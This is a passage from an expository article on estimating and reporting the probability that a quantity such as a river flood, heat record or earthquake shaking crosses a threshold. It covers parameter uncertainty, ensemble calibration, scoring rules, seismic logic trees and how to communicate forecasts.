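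The hydrologist can correct this by also taking the multiplier from the t distribution. With 16 years of data, this sets the level 2.68 sample SDs above the sample mean instead of 2.33, which raises it by about 35 m³/s. Across many rivers, floods then exceed levels set this way in 1% of years.

The error is larger for the distributions that researchers use for extremes. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, simulated many records of 50 annual values from known distributions. They fitted each record by maximum likelihood, the usual way to find best-fit parameters, and calculated how often a new value would exceed the estimated 200-year level. For the generalised extreme value distribution, the standard choice for annual maxima, the annual chance was more than 1%, over twice the intended 0.5%. For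 a normal distribution fitted to 50 values, it would be about 0.7%. Much of the difference probably comes from the extreme value distribution's third parameter, which sets the shape of the tail and is hard to estimate from 50 values.

Jewson and colleagues give the example of a government that manages 1,000 flood defences, each meant to have a 1% chance of failing in a year. The government should expect ten failures a year if those probabilities are right, but about 20 if it designed the defences from 16-year records with the plug-in formula.

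To correct the error, Jewson and colleagues average over the possible parameter values, weighting each by how well it fits the data and by a prior distribution. For ten of the twelve families of distributions they studied, a prior derived from theory removes the bias. For the generalised extreme value distribution, one of the other two, they found a method that greatly reduces it. Their approach gave a shorter return period for the 2018 heatwave at De Bilt in the Netherlands than earlier studies did.

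The same omission can affect the correction of an ensemble. Forecasters often adjust the mean and spread of a weather ensemble using errors from a small number of past forecasts, so the adjustment is itself uncertain. In tests on daily, seasonal and annual forecasts, Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2015), in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration*, found that including this uncertainty made the probabilities more accurate. They attributed the improvement to the tails of the forecast distribution.

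Choosing a less extreme event also reduces the plug-in error. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015), a study of ocean storms, notes that parameter uncertainty matters less for the highest value in a long period than for the extremes of a single year. In the river example, a correct 100-year level has a 39% chance of being exceeded at least once in 50 years. The chance is 82% for the estimate that is 50 m³/s too low and 11% for the one that is 50 m³/s too high. Their average, 46%, is 1.2 times the intended risk, compared with 1.8 times for a single year.

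### What happened with neural networks

Neural-network ensembles show how much these omissions matter. In one early success, *Country-wide Retrieval of Forest Structure From Optical and SAR Satellite Imagery*, Becker, Russo and colleagues (2021) trained five networks to estimate tree height and four other properties of Norwegian forests from satellite images, using airborne laser surveys as the true values. Each network predicted a mean and a variance for each 10-metre square, and they combined the five predictions with the law of total variance.

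They then sorted nearly 20 million test squares into 20 groups by stated variance, and compared each group's stated uncertainty with its actual error. For tree height, each individual network was overconfident at all levels of uncertainty. The ensemble was close to correct, but slightly overconfident where it was least certain. Adding the disagreement between networks therefore removed most of the overconfidence. Becker and colleagues point out that the individual networks were already very good, which they credit to the large and varied training set.

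The test was also fairly easy. Becker and colleagues trained the networks on some strips of each survey area and tested them on others, so the test included no unfamiliar regions. The best estimates were too low for the tallest trees, so a map of squares with a best estimate above 25 m would show too little tall forest. Adding up each square's probability of exceeding 25 m would avoid this underestimate, provided that the distributions are right.

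In a harder test, Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, compared the spread between networks' predictions with their actual error on arrangements of atoms that were mostly hotter or higher in energy than the training data. The networks predicted the forces on atoms, which otherwise requires slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Each ensemble had eight networks with the same design and training data but different random starts. The networks did not output error estimates, so the spread was the only measure of uncertainty.

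| Material | Training data | Multiple of the ensemble's SD that covers 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | Up to 1,000 K | 14 |
| Water | Lowest-energy quarter of the data | 7.7 |
| Benzene | Lowest-energy sixth of the data | 1.4 |
| Normal errors with the right SD | | 1.64 |

For aluminium and water, the typical error was about ten times the spread. If a threshold is one correct SD above the forecast, the probability of exceeding it is 16%, but an SD ten times too small makes the threshold appear ten SDs away and the stated probability practically zero. For benzene, the spread was about right, but Kahle and Zipoli used different network software for it, so the results do not show whether the material or the software caused the difference.

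A simpler experiment suggests why the spread can be so small. Kahle and Zipoli trained networks on ten examples of the energy between two atoms. Outside the range of the examples, all eight networks were wrong in much the same way. Networks with one kind of activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, predicted too low an energy at large distances, and networks with another kind predicted too high an energy. When they mixed the functions at random within each network, the predictions varied more, and their spread became a better guide to the error. The choice of functions is structural, so an ensemble that varies only the random start leaves out the uncertainty from that choice.

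### Ten thousand years from one model

AI has also made it possible to run very large ensembles with little computing. In *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) used ACE2, a neural network that simulates global weather and was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations. From each of 12 starting dates, they ran it 40 times through the ocean temperatures and other outside conditions of 2001 to 2022, which produced 10,560 simulated years (12 × 40 × 22). The 40 passes from each starting date took about 36 hours on one graphics processor.

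Sampling error was small even for very rare events in the contiguous United States. For rainfall that occurs once in 10,000 years or less often, the standard error was mostly under 15% of the estimate, and for temperature it was almost always under 5%. These figures may be slightly too low because the calculation treats neighbouring days as independent.

The large sample also exposed a bias in the common method of fitting a distribution to each year's wettest day. Paciorek and Cooley could read the 1-in-1,000-year rainfall directly from the simulated years, and the fitted values were much too high by comparison, particularly in the wettest places. A distribution fitted to the 499 wettest days of the whole simulation agreed with the direct count. The biased method overstated the risk, whereas leaving out a source of spread would not overstate it so far from the centre of the distribution.

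Running more simulated years would not test whether ACE2 itself is right. In 56% of locations, the fitted distribution implied an upper limit on daily rainfall, whereas earlier studies generally found no limit. Paciorek and Cooley suggest that the earlier studies may have had to include too many ordinary wet days, or that ACE2 may produce fewer extreme storms than the real atmosphere. If ACE2 does produce too few, every simulated year has the same fault, so running more years would not average it out, and a dam designed from the simulations would be too small. All 10,560 simulated years also leave out rain from a climate warmer than that of 2001 to 2022.

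### Adding too much uncertainty

Too much spread has the opposite effect to too little, moving probabilities towards 50%. If the forecaster in the five-model example doubled each standard error to 20 as a precaution, without evidence, the chance of exceeding 125 would rise from 7.6% to 15.7%. The chance of exceeding 145 would rise from 0.13% to 3.2%, a factor of 25. Counting the same noise twice, once within the models and once between them, has a similar effect.

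Flood engineers have argued for decades about whether the correction for parameter uncertainty is too large. *Expected Probability and Annual Damage Estimators* (1997) reviews the dispute. In 1995 the US National Research Council advised against using the correction to estimate flood probabilities and average annual damage, because it generally makes both much too high. This reasoning seems to contradict the finding that plug-in estimates make floods look too rare.

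The two sides measure different errors. The plug-in formula fails when the hydrologist uses the data to choose a height, because floods then exceed the chosen height too often. The National Research Council's objection applies when the height is fixed, as with an existing levee, and the hydrologist estimates its risk. Suppose the levee in the river example can hold flows up to 733 m³/s, and the true risk of a flood exceeding that is 1%. Over many possible 16-year records, the plug-in estimates of that risk average about 1.4% and the corrected estimates about 2.3%, so the correction increases the upward bias.

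Jewson and colleagues argue that forecasters should aim for probabilities that match observed frequencies rather than estimates that average out to the true value. We can't know a river's true flood risk, but we can count how often floods exceed their stated levels. This is a good argument for the correction when someone will act on the probability itself. But an agency adding up the expected damage behind thousands of existing levees has more reason to worry about the upward bias.

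Neither argument supports widening a distribution beyond what the evidence implies. Extra width is not always cautious, because it understates the danger when the best estimate has already passed the threshold. With the threshold at 75, for example, doubling the standard errors lowers the stated chance of crossing from 92% to 84%.

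## Checking the probabilities against outcomes

A forecast of 8% means that about one such forecast in twelve should be followed by a flood, so a single flood does not show that the forecast was wrong. Checking the probabilities requires a long series of forecasts.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the quantity crossed the threshold and 0 if it did not:

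Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of a flood on five occasions:

| Stated chance | Flood? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 0.01 |
| 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.118 |

Someone who gave the overall frequency of floods, 60%, every time would score 0.24. The Brier skill score compares the two scores as 1 − 0.118/0.24, or 0.51. A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, and one who always gives the overall frequency has 0.

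If an event's true probability is q, a forecaster who states p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p equals q, so exaggeration and excessive caution both make the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, and the log score is also proper.

### Calibrated and still useless

A reliability diagram shows whether forecasts are calibrated. The forecaster sorts past forecasts into bins by stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each bin against that probability. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. That variation can be large; with 20 forecasts in the 20% bin, the observed frequency has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

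Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, simulated 60,000 ensemble forecasts of a simple chaotic system. When they gave the ensemble a quarter of the correct initial spread, events with a low stated probability happened more often than forecast, and events with a high one happened less often. Omitting any source of spread should produce the same pattern, because it pushes probabilities away from 50%.

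A forecaster who always states the long-run frequency is calibrated but can't tell a dangerous day from a safe one. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) gives an example from two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast included a range meant to contain the outcome two thirds of the time.

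| Forecast | Outcomes inside the range | Average width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of recent observations, ignoring the weather models | 67.0% | 11.8 millibars |
| Five-member ensemble | 53.9% | 3.9 millibars |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 65.9% | 4.7 millibars |

The first and last forecasts are both nearly calibrated, but the last one's range is less than half as wide. Gneiting and colleagues work from the principle that forecasters should aim for the narrowest distributions that are still calibrated.

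### Where the outcome falls in the ensemble

A rank histogram tests the spread of an ensemble. For each past forecast, the forecaster sorts the members from lowest to highest and notes where the outcome falls among them. If outcomes behave like one more member, every position is equally likely and the histogram is flat. With 51 members there are 52 positions, so the outcome should fall outside the ensemble's range in 2 of 52 cases, or 3.8%.

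| Shape | Usual cause | Chance of passing a threshold above the centre |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped: too many outcomes at both ends | Too little spread | Understated |
| Domed: too many in the middle | Too much spread | Overstated |
| Sloping up towards the highest ranks | Forecasts too low | Understated |
| Sloping down | Forecasts too high | Overstated |

For a forecast distribution without members, the forecaster records the percentile at which each outcome fell. A histogram of those percentiles has the same interpretation.

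In the example of five models with estimates from 80 to 120, leaving out the disagreement between them gives a 5–95% range of 84 to 116. If the full mixture is right, 38% of outcomes will fall outside that range instead of 10%, half of them below 84 and half above 116.

Forecasts that leave out the error within each model, by contrast, sometimes give zero probability to events that then happen. Tippett (2010), in *Constructing Probability Forecasts*, shows this for seasonal temperature forecasts. Counting ensemble members gave zero probability to an unusually warm summer in 1972, which then occurred. Fitting a normal distribution to the members made the probability small but not zero, and raised the Brier skill score over the whole record from 0.46 to 0.52.

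A U-shaped histogram can come from a bias that depends on conditions as well as from too little spread, according to *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001). For example, if a model is too warm in winter and too cold in summer, outcomes fall at both ends of the histogram even if the model's spread is right. A flat histogram does not prove skill, since Saetra and colleagues produced one from pure random noise.

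### Scoring the values near the threshold

The Brier score covers one threshold. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold t:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt

F(t) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at or below t, and the second term is 1 if t is at least the observed value y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS has the same units as the forecast, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. For a river level forecast of 4.0 m with an SD of 0.5 m, the CRPS is 0.12 m if the river reaches 4.0 m and 0.73 m if it reaches 5.0 m. A forecast of 4.0 m with no spread would score 0 m in the first case and 1.0 m in the second.

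Most of this score comes from ordinary values. To focus the score on a flood mark, the forecaster multiplies the squared term by a weight w(t), which can peak around the mark or be 1 above it and 0 below. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) points out that, with the second choice, the score depends on the total probability forecast below the mark but not on how that probability is distributed there.

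Scoring only the days on which a flood happened rewards false alarms. If floods happen on 10% of days, a forecaster who says 10% every day has a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.81 on flood days, while one who always says 90% scores 0.01. Over all days, their scores are 0.09 and 0.73. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024), which tests an AI weather ensemble, calls this the forecaster's dilemma and uses a threshold-weighted CRPS to avoid it.

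The dilemma affects real comparisons. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested forecasts of extreme heat over land in 2022, including temperatures above the 1979–2017 record for the place, month and hour. They compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one, both as issued and after a statistical correction. The table shows ratios for forecasts three days ahead. A ratio above 1 means the event happened more often than the forecasts implied.

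| Ensemble | Observed / forecast, hottest tenth | Observed / forecast, records | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 1.14 | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 0.89 | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | about 1 | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | about 0.95 | about 0.95 | 11–21% |

The last column counts only records that happened. By that measure, the corrected ensemble is as good as the AI models, but it also forecast far too many records. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which penalises those false alarms, improved by 11–12% with the correction and by 22–24% with WeatherNext2.

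### When the observations contain errors

Observations have measurement error, which can make a good ensemble look too narrow. Saetra and colleagues gave their simulated ensemble exactly the right spread and then added noise to the observations. The rank histogram became strongly U-shaped, while the reliability diagram hardly changed. When they added noise of the same size to every member, the histogram was flat again.

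They found the same problem in ECMWF's wave forecasts. In the three-day forecasts, more than 25% of buoy readings fell in the two extreme ranks, compared with an expected share of about 4%. Adding the estimated observation error to the ensemble members reduced this to under 10%, which is still above the expected share, so some of the misses probably came from the forecasts. A forecast of the recorded value should already include observation error, so none needs to be added before checking it.

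Scores need a similar correction. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) proposes scoring rules that account for error in the observations. The choice of data matters a great deal for extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 795,818 record temperatures in ECMWF's operational data and 622,799 in the ERA5 reconstruction, but only 317,268 were in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records than the AI models at some lead times. The AI models did better with either dataset after a correction for the disagreement between the two, and also did better at 5,778 weather stations.

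### Crossings that are rare or have never happened

Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance of crossing the threshold in each forecast, and a critic thinks the chance is 8%. In 130 independent forecasts, we would expect 2.6 crossings if the forecaster is right and 10.4 if the critic is. If we side with the critic when there are six or more crossings, and with the forecaster otherwise, the chance of choosing wrongly is just under 5% whichever of them is right.

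Fewer forecasts make it much harder to tell the two probabilities apart. Suppose we have 50 forecasts and reject 2% if there are three or more crossings, and 8% if there are fewer. We would then reject 2% when it is correct in 8% of cases, and reject 8% when it is correct in 23%. Twenty forecasts without a crossing favour 2% over 8% by odds of only 3.5 to 1.

Collecting 130 forecasts of annual floods on one river takes 130 years. A hydrologist can pool many rivers, but one storm may flood several of them, so their outcomes are not always independent. If the forecasts come in groups of ten and 30% of the variance is between groups (ρ = 0.3), the design effect is 3.7, and the hydrologist needs about 480 forecasts instead of 130.

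The Brier score does little to distinguish good from bad forecasts when the probabilities are small. If the true chance is 8%, a forecaster who always states 8% has an expected score of 0.0736, and one who always states 2% has 0.0772. The first score is less than 5% lower, although the second forecaster understates the risk by a factor of four.

One response is to check lower thresholds, which the quantity crosses more often. If a forecaster gets the frequency of minor floods wrong, there is little reason to trust the probability of a major one. But a good result at a low threshold is weaker evidence that the probabilities at higher thresholds are right. In the test of heat forecasts, temperatures in the hottest tenth occurred 14% more often than ECMWF's ensemble predicted, and records occurred 48% more often. A forecaster should therefore check several thresholds to see whether the error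 grows as the threshold rises.

Researchers can also forecast past periods, using only the information available at the time. The networks that predicted when warming would reach 1.1°C passed such a test. Hindsight can still affect the choice of method. A researcher who tries twenty models and keeps the one that best predicts past floods has used the outcomes to choose it, even if no model was given data from after its forecast date.

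If no crossing has ever happened, simulations can supply some:

1. Choose one model to stand for the real world, and remove it and its close relatives from the ensemble.
2. Treat its simulated past as the observations, and use the other models to forecast its future.
3. Compare the forecast with what happens in the chosen model.
4. Repeat with each model in turn.

When the estimate of 120 in the five-model example stands for the truth, the other four models give a 4.6% chance of a value that high, so it falls just outside their 5–95% range. The estimate of 80 falls just outside at the other end. Two misses in five would suggest that the ranges are too narrow, but this check ignores the standard error of 10 in each estimate that stands for the truth, which acts like observation error. Adding this error to the forecasts raises the chance of at least 120 to 8.4%, and both estimates then fall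 inside the ranges.

This test can show that an ensemble is too narrow to cover even its own members, but it can't reveal a fault that all the models share, because the simulated truth has that fault too.

### Correcting forecasts with past errors

If past forecasts were consistently too low or too narrow, the forecaster can correct the next one. Gneiting and colleagues do this by regression, in a method called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). From members X₁ to Xₘ with variance S², EMOS produces a normal distribution with

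mean = a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ

variance = c + dS²

The constant a and the weights b correct the bias. The coefficients c and d correct the spread, and d determines how much the forecast widens when the members disagree. Gneiting and colleagues chose the values of a, b, c and d that minimised the CRPS over the latest 40 days with data.

Before the correction, a range that should have contained two thirds of temperatures contained 28.7%. Afterwards it contained 68.6% and was about twice as wide. Removing only each member's bias, which also narrowed the ensemble slightly, raised the figure to only 31.1%. If the original low coverage was due entirely to too little spread, and the errors were normally distributed, the ensemble's standard deviation was about 38% of the correct one. The ensemble would then have assigned a probability of 0.4% to events that happened 16% of the time.

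*Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, Probabilistic Bias Correction, for forecasts of weekly weather about three and four weeks ahead. The method divides past weather into five equally likely bins and uses the share of ensemble members in each bin as its initial probability. One model corrects these probabilities according to place, date and bin, while another blends them with recent weather and long-run frequencies. The final forecast is the average of the two models' results.

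In tests on 2016 to 2024, Guan and colleagues retrained the models daily with only the data available on each forecast date. Compared with ECMWF's standard correction, their method improved rainfall forecasts in 98% of grid cells and temperature forecasts in 91–92%. ECMWF's real-time contest is stronger evidence, because nobody knew the outcomes in advance. An entry that combined two versions of the method came first for every variable and lead time in autumn 2025, against 34 other teams and the models of six forecasting centres.

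For temperatures in the top 5%, a version trained on extremes raised the Brier skill score of forecasts three weeks ahead from 0.07 to about 0.11. Its Brier score was therefore still only about 11% better than that of always forecasting the long-run frequency. For heavy rain around recorded floods, the method raised the raw ensemble's skill by 76–92%, while the standard correction reduced it to almost zero, even though that correction works on average.

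### When past errors stop being a guide

A correction based on past errors works only if future errors resemble them. When Gneiting and colleagues trained their correction on fewer than 30 days of pressure forecasts, the corrected ranges were too narrow. With more than 45 days, accuracy slowly declined, probably because the models' biases changed with the season.

Old errors can become irrelevant when the model or the world changes. An upgrade may remove the bias that a correction was fitted to, and a new dam changes how a river responds to rain. The threshold may also be outside the range of the data. EMOS corrections fitted mostly to ordinary days caused ECMWF's ensemble to predict too many heat records. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to the normal distribution's tail being too heavy for such extremes.

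When there are no past forecast errors for the event itself, people may look at a forecaster's record on other questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including domain experts and "superforecasters" with proven records, about long-term risks from AI, pandemics and other causes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these, so their records give little reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate on three-year questions, it might not be more accurate on questions about the end of the century.

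## Reporting the result

A reader usually sees only the forecaster's report, so the report has to show what the probability means and how easily it could change. It should give the event, the exceedance probability, a percentile range, the uncertainties included and left out, and each model's result and weight.

Suppose the five models from the earlier example forecast how far a river will peak above its normal level. Their estimates are again 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 cm, each with an error of 10 cm, which here includes natural variability and gauge error. A town on the river floods above 125 cm.

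| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The highest reading at the Mill Bridge gauge from 3 to 9 March is above 125 cm |
| Probability | About 8% (a 92% chance that the river stays at or below 125 cm) |
| 5–95% range of the peak | 72 to 128 cm |
| Probability under each model | Below 0.1%, below 0.1%, 0.6%, 7% and 31%, from the lowest estimate to the highest |
| Weights | 20% each, because there are too few past floods to rank the models |
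| Included | Error within each model, disagreement between models, natural variability, gauge error |
| Left out | Ice jams, a failure of the upstream dam, any fault common to all five models |
| Effect of the weights | 13% if the model with the highest estimate has a weight of 40% |

This example of a bad report on the same forecast has at least six faults: "Our five models show a 0% risk of flooding this week. We expect a peak of 100 cm, within a range of 80 to 120 cm."

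| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "flooding" | There is no gauge or level, so nobody can check later whether the event happened |
| "this week" | The period depends on when someone reads the report |
| "0%" | This is a count of best estimates, which ignores the error within each model |
| "a range of 80 to 120 cm" | These are the lowest and highest best estimates, but readers will take them for limits on the peak |
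| "our five models" | Without weights or separate results, readers cannot see that one model gives 31% |
| Nothing on omissions | Readers may assume that the figure covers ice jams |

The Royal Meteorological Society's *How to interpret an ensemble forecast* describes showing an ensemble's range by percentiles or by its lowest and highest members. Percentiles are better for a report because the extremes depend on only two members and tend to move apart as the ensemble grows.

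### One number or several

Many reports omit the result under each model, which takes up space. Marzocchi and Montanari (2026) object that a 15% probability reported on its own could come from models that agree or from averaging models that differ widely. Earthquake engineers have argued for decades about which of these figures to use.

To design a nuclear power plant, engineers need the annual chance that shaking at the site will exceed a given strength. They usually calculate it with a logic tree, which branches at every question the analysts are unsure about, such as whether there are active faults nearby. Each path through the tree is a complete model, and multiplying the weights of its branches gives the model's weight.

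McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, argue that if a decision needs a single figure, the weighted mean over all the models is always the best one. Abrahamson and Bommer (2005) preferred percentiles of the models' results. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, notes that engineers who use percentiles usually take the 85th or 90th.

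The choice matters most when one model is extreme:

| Model | Weight | Exceedances per million years | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| B | 25% | 20 | 5 |
| C | 30% | 30 | 9 |
| D | 20% | 45 | 9 |
| E | 5% | 1,500 | 75 |
| Mean | | | 100 |

The median is 30 and the 85th percentile is 45. The mean is more than twice the 85th percentile, and three quarters of it comes from model E, which the experts consider unlikely. If they lowered model E's weight from 5% to 1% and scaled up the others, the mean would fall to 41, while the median and the 85th percentile would stay the same. Few experts could explain why the weight should be 5% and not 1%, which is a good reason to distrust the mean here. A percentile also lets an official choose openly how cautious to be.

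Because the percentiles are so stable, they can also miss a large increase in danger. If model E gave 15,000 exceedances instead of 1,500, the 85th percentile would still be 45, although the danger would be much greater. Unlike the percentiles, the mean can be added across sites. A regulator responsible for 1,000 such sites should expect 0.1 exceedances a year, and multiplying that by the damage from each gives the expected annual damage. McGuire, Cornell and Toro point out that the mean fits existing safety goals and cost-benefit analysis.

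Percentiles also depend on how the analyst divides the uncertainty between randomness and lack of knowledge. A review by the US National Academies compares a model that treats earthquakes as random across a region with one that has many faults of uncertain position and size. When little is known about the faults, both models give about the same mean, but their percentiles differ greatly because the second treats much more of the uncertainty as lack of knowledge.

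Another objection to the mean is that the weights are not real probabilities, since no model of the Earth is exactly true. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that this is a problem only if a weight is the probability that a model is true. Other defenders of the mean define a weight as the probability that a model is the one engineers should use.

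Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), use biased coins to explain the dispute. Tim has two coins, with a 40% and a 30% chance of heads. Tom has three, with 70%, 70% and 80%. If someone picks a boy at random and then one of his coins at random, the chance of heads is 54%. If the boy and coin are picked again before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But if the same unknown coin is used every time, the long-run frequency will be 30, 40, 70 or 80%, not 54%. They argue that earthquake hazard resembles the second case, so the mean is not the true hazard.

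The mean is still the right probability for the next toss in both cases, but it becomes misleading when someone applies it to many tosses. The chance of ten tails in a row is 0.04% with a new random coin each time and 0.9% with the same coin throughout. Similarly, the regulator's average of 0.1 exceedances a year combines a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.05 with a 5% chance that it is 1.5. The mean is therefore the right figure for the exceedance probability, but a report with enough room should also give the separate results, which show how far that probability could move if someone found out which model was right.

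Engineers usually fix a frequency, such as once in 10,000 years, and look up the shaking to design for. In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Bommer and Scherbaum (2008) suggest a third option. They think it may be more rational to average the levels of shaking that the models give for that frequency than to average the models' frequencies at each level of shaking and find the level where the mean equals the fixed frequency.

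Suppose that shaking twice as strong occurs a quarter as often, and that the logarithms of the models' estimates of shaking are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. To show the difference, the table gives the design shaking as a multiple of the median.

| Summary | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average shaking at the chosen frequency | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Shaking at which the mean frequency equals the chosen one | 1.04 | 1.28 |
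| 84th percentile | 1.22 | 1.65 |

After comparing 30 studies of single sites, Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026) recommend in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* that every study report its total model uncertainty. They cite earlier research that found a σ of about 0.2 in regional studies and about 0.5 in the most formal expert studies. They also cite Cornell's 1992 comparison of two sets of studies of American nuclear plants. The medians were broadly similar, but one set had more widely spread percentiles and therefore much higher means.

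### When nobody can defend the weights

When the experts cannot justify any particular weights, the forecaster can report bounds on the probability. Zanetti points out that experts often give only verbal judgments of the models, which an analyst then turns into numbers somewhat arbitrarily.

If the weights are unrestricted, the mixture can lie anywhere between the lowest and highest results of the individual models. For the river, that range is practically 0% to 31%, which is of little use. If the experts agree that each of the five models deserves a weight between 10% and 40%, the range narrows to between 4% and 14%. The forecaster finds the upper bound by giving 40% to the model with the highest probability, 30% to the next highest, and 10% to each of the other three. For the lower bound, the two largest weights go to the models with the lowest probabilities.

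Bounds can also help experts agree. The European Food Safety Authority has recommended since 2019 that its assessors express uncertainty as a probability. Raices Cruz notes that approximate probabilities may be enough for a decision when experts struggle to name a precise one.

A range is harder for a decision-maker to use. If a town puts up barriers whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10%, it needs a second rule for a forecast of 4 to 14%, which includes values on both sides of that threshold. Zanetti favours ranking ranges by how confident the experts are in them. They might have high confidence in 0 to 31% and only medium confidence in 4 to 14%. When more is at stake, the decision-maker should require more confidence and so consider a wider range. This is sensible, but the limits of 10% and 40% are themselves judgments, so using bounds still leaves the problem of choosing numbers.

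### Allowing for missing structures

The IPCC, the international climate panel, had to allow for processes that all its models might get wrong, so in its fifth assessment, in 2013, it called the 5–95% range of the models' temperature projections only "likely". The panel uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. It thus allowed a chance of up to 34% that warming would fall outside the range, rather than the 10% implied by the models' range.

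For the intermediate emissions scenario, the panel's range was 1.1 to 2.6°C of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100. The models alone implied a 5% chance of more than 2.6°C. The panel's wording allows up to 17%, if the probability outside the range is the same on both sides. For a normal distribution, going from 5% to 17% is equivalent to multiplying the SD by 1.7. The chance of exceeding a threshold two of the original SDs above the centre then rises from 2.3% to 12%.

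This adjustment serves the same purpose as a discrepancy term, but it rests on expert judgment rather than a measured error. It is easy to apply and better than treating the models as complete. Its main weakness is that "likely" has no upper limit, so readers cannot tell whether the panel meant 66% or 85%.

The sixth assessment, in 2021, instead combined the model projections of global temperature with observed past warming and with separate evidence on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. This reduced the influence of the models that warm too much. The panel had enough confidence in the resulting 5–95% ranges to call them "very likely". For the intermediate scenario, the range was 2.1 to 3.5°C above 1850–1900 by 2081–2100.

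For sea level, the panel did not think it understood ice-sheet collapse well enough to do the same. It gave "likely" ranges and stated separately that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 under very high emissions. The panel also rates its confidence from "very low" to "very high". In its guidance, it warns against interpreting these terms as probabilities, so "medium confidence" does not mean 50%.

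### What a small ensemble can resolve

A probability estimated by counting how many of M equally weighted members cross the threshold can only be a multiple of 1/M, so 51 members are too few to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

A count of zero does not mean 0% either. If the true chance is p, the probability that none of M independent members passes the threshold is (1 − p)ᴹ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

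p ≈ −ln(0.05)/M ≈ 3/M

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives about 6% for 51 members, 1.2% for 250, and 30% for ten, where the exact limit is 26%. The Wilson interval's upper limit for 51 members was 7% because that interval leaves only 2.5% above it.

If none of an ensemble's 51 members crosses the threshold, a forecaster should write "none of the 51 members, so probably below 6%". Fitting a distribution to the members can give a smaller figure, but that figure depends on the shape chosen for the tail. The 6% limit assumes that the members are independent and share no fault.

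The same caution applies to the number of digits reported. The mixture gave 7.6% for the five models, while other defensible calculations gave values from 3.9% to 10.6%. "About 8%" is therefore as precise as the evidence allows, and perhaps slightly too precise. ECMWF's 73% for Cyclone Arnab had a standard error of 6 percentage points, so "about 70%" would have been enough.

### Whether people understand probabilities

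Mylne (2023) reviewed the evidence on communicating probabilities for the Met Office, the UK's weather service, in *Communicating Probability Forecasts*. He concluded that most people understand probabilities and make better decisions with them when they are presented clearly. His peer-reviewed 2026 review, which draws on 25 years of research, reached the same conclusion, according to the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*. Many forecasters have left probabilities out because they expected the public to misunderstand them.

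In one experiment that Mylne describes, students earned money by choosing the more likely of several temperature outcomes. Those who saw a single forecast temperature chose correctly 68.5% of the time, and those who also saw the uncertainty did so 85.2% of the time. Students of business, science and the humanities benefited about equally. Researchers tested a wider public with an online game on social media, in which more than 8,000 players decided when and where to sell ice cream. Players did better with a number such as 40% than with a symbol or a rating of high, medium or low. Those who saw only a rain symbol overestimated the chance of rain.

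People have more trouble understanding what the probability refers to. Some take a 10% chance of rain to mean rain over 10% of the area or for 10% of the time. Stating the chance of no rain as well made this mistake less common, so the specimen report also gives the 92%. Words alone are unreliable because people may interpret a "slight chance" as 1 to 5% for a shower but 10 to 15% for a hurricane. Mylne therefore recommends putting a number next to the words. In a survey for the Met Office, some people thought a figure like 73% suggested too much precision.

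The evidence is good for everyday weather but weaker for something like a 1-in-10,000 annual risk, because most of these tests used ordinary rain and temperature forecasts and small rewards.

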